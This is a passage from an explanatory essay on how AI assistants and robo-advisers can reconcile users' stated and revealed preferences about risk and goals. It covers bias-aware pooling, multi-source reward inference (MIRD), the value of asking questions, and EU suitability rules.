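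Real trips implied that business travelers would pay about $10 to save an hour. Survey answers implied $3, and the joint model implied $4. All three figures are imprecise because the effect of travel time wasn't statistically significant in any of the models. There is also reason to doubt that the two sources share one $\beta$. By a rough calculation from the published results, two separate models fit the data significantly better than the joint one, although repeated answers from the same people exaggerate the difference. The survey data came only from bus and car passengers, who may just value time less than train passengers do.

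For risk preferences, the shared number would be $r$. The survey term could account for a general tendency to pick the safe option in surveys, but it couldn't correct the estimate if hypothetical questions change $r$ itself.

Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, sort people into types by their statements, then look at what each type does. For example, one job seeker might report a 90% chance of accepting any job, and another a 90% chance if the wage is high and 10% otherwise. Both may exaggerate, but the wage clearly matters more to the second. The method assumes that the same hidden traits, such as risk aversion, drive both statements and decisions, but not that the stated and actual trade-offs are the same.

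In an American survey of older people, respondents' statements implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates based on what people later did were smaller, and estimates that combined the two were close to the smaller ones. An assistant with many users could apply the same idea by finding earlier users who answered its questions the same way and checking what they later booked. It wouldn't have to assume the answers were accurate, but it would need records from many people.

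### A statement as one more choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), a machine-learning paper, takes a different approach to putting words and actions in one model. It treats a statement as a choice from all the things the person could have said. Each possible statement $c$ corresponds to some behavior $\psi(c)$, such as the trips that would satisfy an instruction. The model assumes the person picks statements by the Boltzmann formula, with the expected reward of $\psi(c)$ as the value of saying $c$. The formula's sensitivity, $\beta$, can differ between words and actions. The learner combines several pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities.

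A system can also learn from what a person didn't say. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Similarly, a traveler who says "be careful with connections" instead of "never risk a missed connection" probably accepts some risk.

Suppose a traveler says "play it safe" but books a tight connection. She prefers either the safe connection or the tight one by one unit of reward, and before seeing her statement or booking, we think the two are equally likely. If $\beta$ is 0.5 for statements and 2 for bookings, her statement multiplies the odds that she prefers the safe connection by $e^{0.5}$, or 1.6. Her booking multiplies the odds that she prefers the tight one by $e^2$, or 7.4. Together they imply an 82% chance that she prefers the tight connection.

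Now suppose she gives the same instruction on ten trips but books only once herself. The formula then implies a 95% chance that she prefers the safe connection. It counts each repetition as new evidence because it assumes the errors in different statements are unrelated. But if she misdescribes herself, she will probably do so in the same way every time.

### Why conflict should lower confidence

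The same problem arises when a system averages two estimates. Suppose a user's choices imply a risk-aversion parameter of 0.4 and her survey answers imply 1.2, each with a standard error of 0.2. The usual method weights each estimate $r_i$ by its precision. If $s_i$ is its standard error and $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of a possible bias in that source, the combined estimate and its standard error are

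$$\hat r=\frac{\sum_i r_i/(s_i^2+\tau_i^2)}{\sum_i 1/(s_i^2+\tau_i^2)},\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/(s_i^2+\tau_i^2)}}$$

Simple pooling assumes there is no bias, so $\tau_i=0$.

| Assumption about bias | Combined estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None in either source | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Standard deviation of 0.5 in each | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 in choices, 0.5 in answers | 0.57 | 0.25 |

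Simple pooling makes the system more confident than either source alone would justify, even though the sources disagree. Its 95% range runs from about 0.5 to 1.1, which excludes both sources' estimates. If neither source were biased, a gap this large between them would occur only about once in 200 cases. If the system allows for a bias of 0.5 in each source, the gap is unsurprising and the range widens to about 0.05 to 1.55.

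The last row shows how much depends on which source the developer trusts. The developer can't tell which to trust from the user's own data, because the same gap would appear if her choices were biased, her answers were biased, or both were. A developer could estimate typical biases from other users who have given both kinds of evidence, or from later behavior.

More evidence of the same kind hardly helps. Even with unlimited choices and answers, the standard error in the second row would fall only from 0.38 to 0.35, because the biases would remain. A third source with an unrelated bias and the same precision would lower the standard error to 0.31. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a related result for reward functions, that combining two sources reduces ambiguity if each can rule out something the other can't. But most kinds of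 data about rewards seem to have similar ambiguities.

Because the model uses a fixed bias of 0.5, the standard error would be 0.38 even if both sources had implied exactly 0.8. A better model would also estimate how large the biases are, so that agreement between the sources could reduce the standard error.

The model can also cover several domains by giving each user a general level of caution and a departure from it in money, health, travel and so on. Evidence about money would then shift the estimate for travel, but by less than evidence about travel would. Each domain needs its own average, because people who are bold about their careers are often careful about their health. A bias in someone's answers may also carry over between domains. If a user describes herself as more cautious than she is about everything, combining her answers from five domains won't remove the error, and the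 system needs at least some real choices to detect it.

### Two sources that want different things

Sources can also disagree about the goal itself. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant that she wants the shortest flight but has usually picked cheap ones. Her options are a 9-hour flight for $1, a 5-hour flight for $2, a 2-hour flight for $6 and a 1-hour flight for $9. Her words imply that an hour has nine times the weight of a dollar, and her past choices imply the reverse.

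If the assistant averages the weights, it books the 5-hour flight, which neither source recommends. The assistant has no evidence that this is a good compromise, though it may be. Multiplying the probabilities is no better, because every possible goal is very unlikely according to at least one source, so the result can depend on improbable details of the two models. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the assistant should regard all four flights as possibly the best and ask Alice.

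Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) is a method for cases where the system must act before it knows more. It first simulates what an agent would do if it followed each source. It then mixes the two sets of behavior in a random proportion and infers a reward function that would explain the mixture. Repeating this produces many candidate reward functions. Following any of them is provably no worse for the person than following the worse of the two sources. This guarantee is weak if both sources are badly wrong.

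The system also needs a reason to keep its options open. For each action $a$ in situation $s$, it calculates how much worse it could then do under each candidate reward function $R$ than if it did nothing ($\varnothing$):

$$\text{Impact}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_R\big[\max\big(Q_R(s,\varnothing)-Q_R(s,a),\,0\big)\big]$$

The system subtracts a multiple of this impact from each action's value when it chooses its next step. It can therefore start on a plan that would eventually become irreversible, and stop before the step that would rule out something the person may want.

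The tests took place in a simulated kitchen. An agent could turn flour into dough and then make either cake or toast, or it could make pasta directly from the flour. None of these steps could be undone. The table compares MIRD with a variant, MIRD-IF, that also considers combinations in which one source is right about cake and the other about toast. Of the first two methods, one adds the sources' rewards and the other pools them with a fixed amount of noise.

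| Method | Both sources want cake | One wants cake, one wants toast | Same conflict, but both mildly like pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the rewards | Makes cake | Makes toast | Makes cake or toast |
| Pool with fixed noise | Doesn't make cake | Less reliable than MIRD | Keeps the flour |
| MIRD | Makes cake | Most reliable at making dough and waiting, but sometimes does nothing | Makes dough |
| MIRD-IF | Makes cake | Similar, slightly less reliable | Keeps the flour |

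Pooling with fixed noise fails even when the sources agree, for the same reason that the standard error stayed at 0.38 in the earlier example. The agent still assigns a substantial probability to the person disliking cake.

The last column has no single right answer. If one of the two sources is right, pasta is never the best meal and the agent should make dough. If each source is wrong about its favorite, pasta is the best meal and the agent should keep the flour. So even a cautious system has to assume something about how its sources go wrong. The researchers ran each test only five times, with mostly handwritten rewards, and didn't test asking questions. The results illustrate the trade-off but don't show how well any of these methods would work with people.

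### What each response costs

Suppose the user with the conflicting estimates has $10,000 to invest for a year, and assume for simplicity that $r$ is either 0.4 or 1.2. A deposit is certain to end at $10,300. A mixed fund has an even chance of ending at $8,500 or $12,500, and a stock fund has an even chance of ending at $5,000 or $18,000. The table shows the certainty equivalents.

| Option | Worth if r = 0.4 | Worth if r = 1.2 | Largest loss from choosing wrongly |
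|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | $10,300 | $10,300 | $398 |
| Mixed fund | $10,423 | $10,269 | $275 |
| Stock fund | $10,698 | $9,107 | $1,193 |

Although the deposit can't lose money, choosing it when the evidence conflicts can leave the user worse off. If her $r$ is 0.4, the deposit is worth $398 less to her than the stock fund, and she would lose a similar amount every year the system stayed cautious. Some caution is reasonable, because a mistake toward too much risk costs three times as much here as a mistake toward too little. But the deposit is the best choice only if the probability that $r$ is 0.4 is below about 20%, and the stock fund is best only if that probability is above about 81%.

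For risk attitudes between the two, the mixed fund is best. It is never more than $275 worse than the best option, so it is the natural choice for a system designed to choose something acceptable under every plausible attitude. But it isn't the best option for either of the two attitudes, and if the range of plausible attitudes is wide enough, no option may be acceptable under all of them.

Asking a question takes the user's time, and the answer may be wrong. If the two attitudes are equally likely, the mixed fund falls short of the best option by $153 on average, so a perfectly reliable answer would be worth $153. An answer that was right 90% of the time would be worth about $73. One that was right 80% of the time would be worth about ten cents, because the mixed fund would still be the best choice or close to it. So before asking another survey question, a system should check whether any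 likely answer would change its decision.

Jeon and colleagues show how a system could choose which type of question to ask by taking how much it expects to learn from each and subtracting the burden on the user. In their tests, demonstrations were the most useful at first and comparisons later. Krasheninnikov and colleagues add that questions should be relevant and timely. For example, a household robot shouldn't have to learn how its owner wants the walls painted before it can bake a cake.

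A reversible step lets the user react to a real outcome. The system could keep the money in the deposit for a month and show her how the funds performed. If her $r$ is 0.4, the delay costs her roughly a twelfth of the $398, or $33. A refundable ticket does the same for a traveler, but it usually costs more. Reversible steps also fail if the user never looks at the result, because a system that treats silence as approval will make a temporary choice permanent.

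A default, such as the middle of the five risk classes, takes no effort to apply and may suit most people. But it ignores what this user has said and done, and a firm that sets the default may choose one that earns it more. Leaving the conflict to a language model is also a kind of default, since models differ in how heavily they weight instructions.

### Automated investment advice

Firms that give automated investment advice (robo-advice) face this problem every day, and European Union law limits how they can solve it. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2022) describe what a firm must find out before it recommends an investment or manages a client's money: the client's knowledge, financial situation and goals, including how much risk the client will accept and what losses the client can bear. The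 firm can't give advice without this information.

The firm is responsible for judging what is suitable and shouldn't suggest that the client decides. A client's stated willingness to take risks therefore isn't enough to justify a risky portfolio if the client couldn't afford the losses. ESMA also tells firms to consider showing clients examples of possible gains and losses, and to check that answers are consistent instead of relying on clients' assessments of their own knowledge. Robo-advisers must explain whether a person is involved and whether the advice is based only on the questionnaire.

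These rules make the firm responsible but don't ensure that its questionnaire is accurate. A 2017 review from the CFA Institute found that practitioners and firms had designed nearly all tests of risk tolerance, and that few followed recognized principles of test design. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which six standard questionnaires gave weakly correlated results for the same investors. It also describes a proposal by Singapore's financial regulator that robo-advisers resolve inconsistent answers by asking further questions or contacting the client.

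A client whose answers are inconclusive depends heavily on the firm's default, so it matters whether the firm profits from the products it recommends. In November 2026, the European Parliament voted down a directive on a related problem, which would have required fund managers to prove that they offer value for money (Mulder, 2026, *EU Friday*).

Alsabah and colleagues propose learning from the portfolios that clients choose. Each month, their simulated adviser either asks the client to choose a portfolio or invests on its current estimate. Asking costs 0.08% of the portfolio, which is about an hour of a typical client's time. The client wants the highest value of

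$$\mathbb{E}[X]-\theta\,\mathrm{Var}[X]$$

where $X$ is the return and $\theta$ measures risk aversion. If stocks return $\mu$ on average with variance $\sigma^2$, and a safe asset returns $f$, the best share to hold in stocks is

$$w=\frac{\mu-f}{2\theta\sigma^2}$$

The adviser can calculate a value of $\theta$ from each choice of $w$, but the client makes mistakes. With the study's figures for an average market, a client whose true $\theta$ is 5 should hold 42% in stocks. The simulated mistakes could lead her to choose anything from about 27% to 96%. The adviser averages the values of $\theta$ from five such choices, and the stock share implied by this average is typically between 37% and 50%.

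The adviser then stops asking in that market, and asks five more times when it first encounters a calmer or more volatile one. Within about two years, clients do almost as well as they would with an adviser that knew their preferences from the start. They also do better than clients who choose for themselves, even if choosing costs them nothing, because the adviser averages out their mistakes. However, one of the formal guarantees requires more than 20,000 choices from this client in each market to be 95% sure of finding $\theta$ to the nearest 0.1. The simulations suggest that an adviser doesn't need that much precision to invest well.

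The good results depend on the assumption that clients are right on average. If a client consistently overestimates stock returns, averaging her choices won't remove the error. Alsabah and colleagues say that their analysis extends easily to consistent errors, but the adviser would have to know the size of the error, which it can't learn from the choices. The adviser also learns a separate $\theta$ for each type of market, because investors tend to take more risk after prices have risen. This treats the extra risk-taking as a change in preference, although many clients might see it as a mistake.

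A questionnaire could help with both problems. If a client's answers imply much more caution than her five choices do, the adviser has reason to suspect a consistent error and to ask what returns she expects. The adviser could hold a mixed portfolio in the meantime. Alsabah and colleagues didn't test this, and their clients were simulated, so we don't know how much it would improve the advice.
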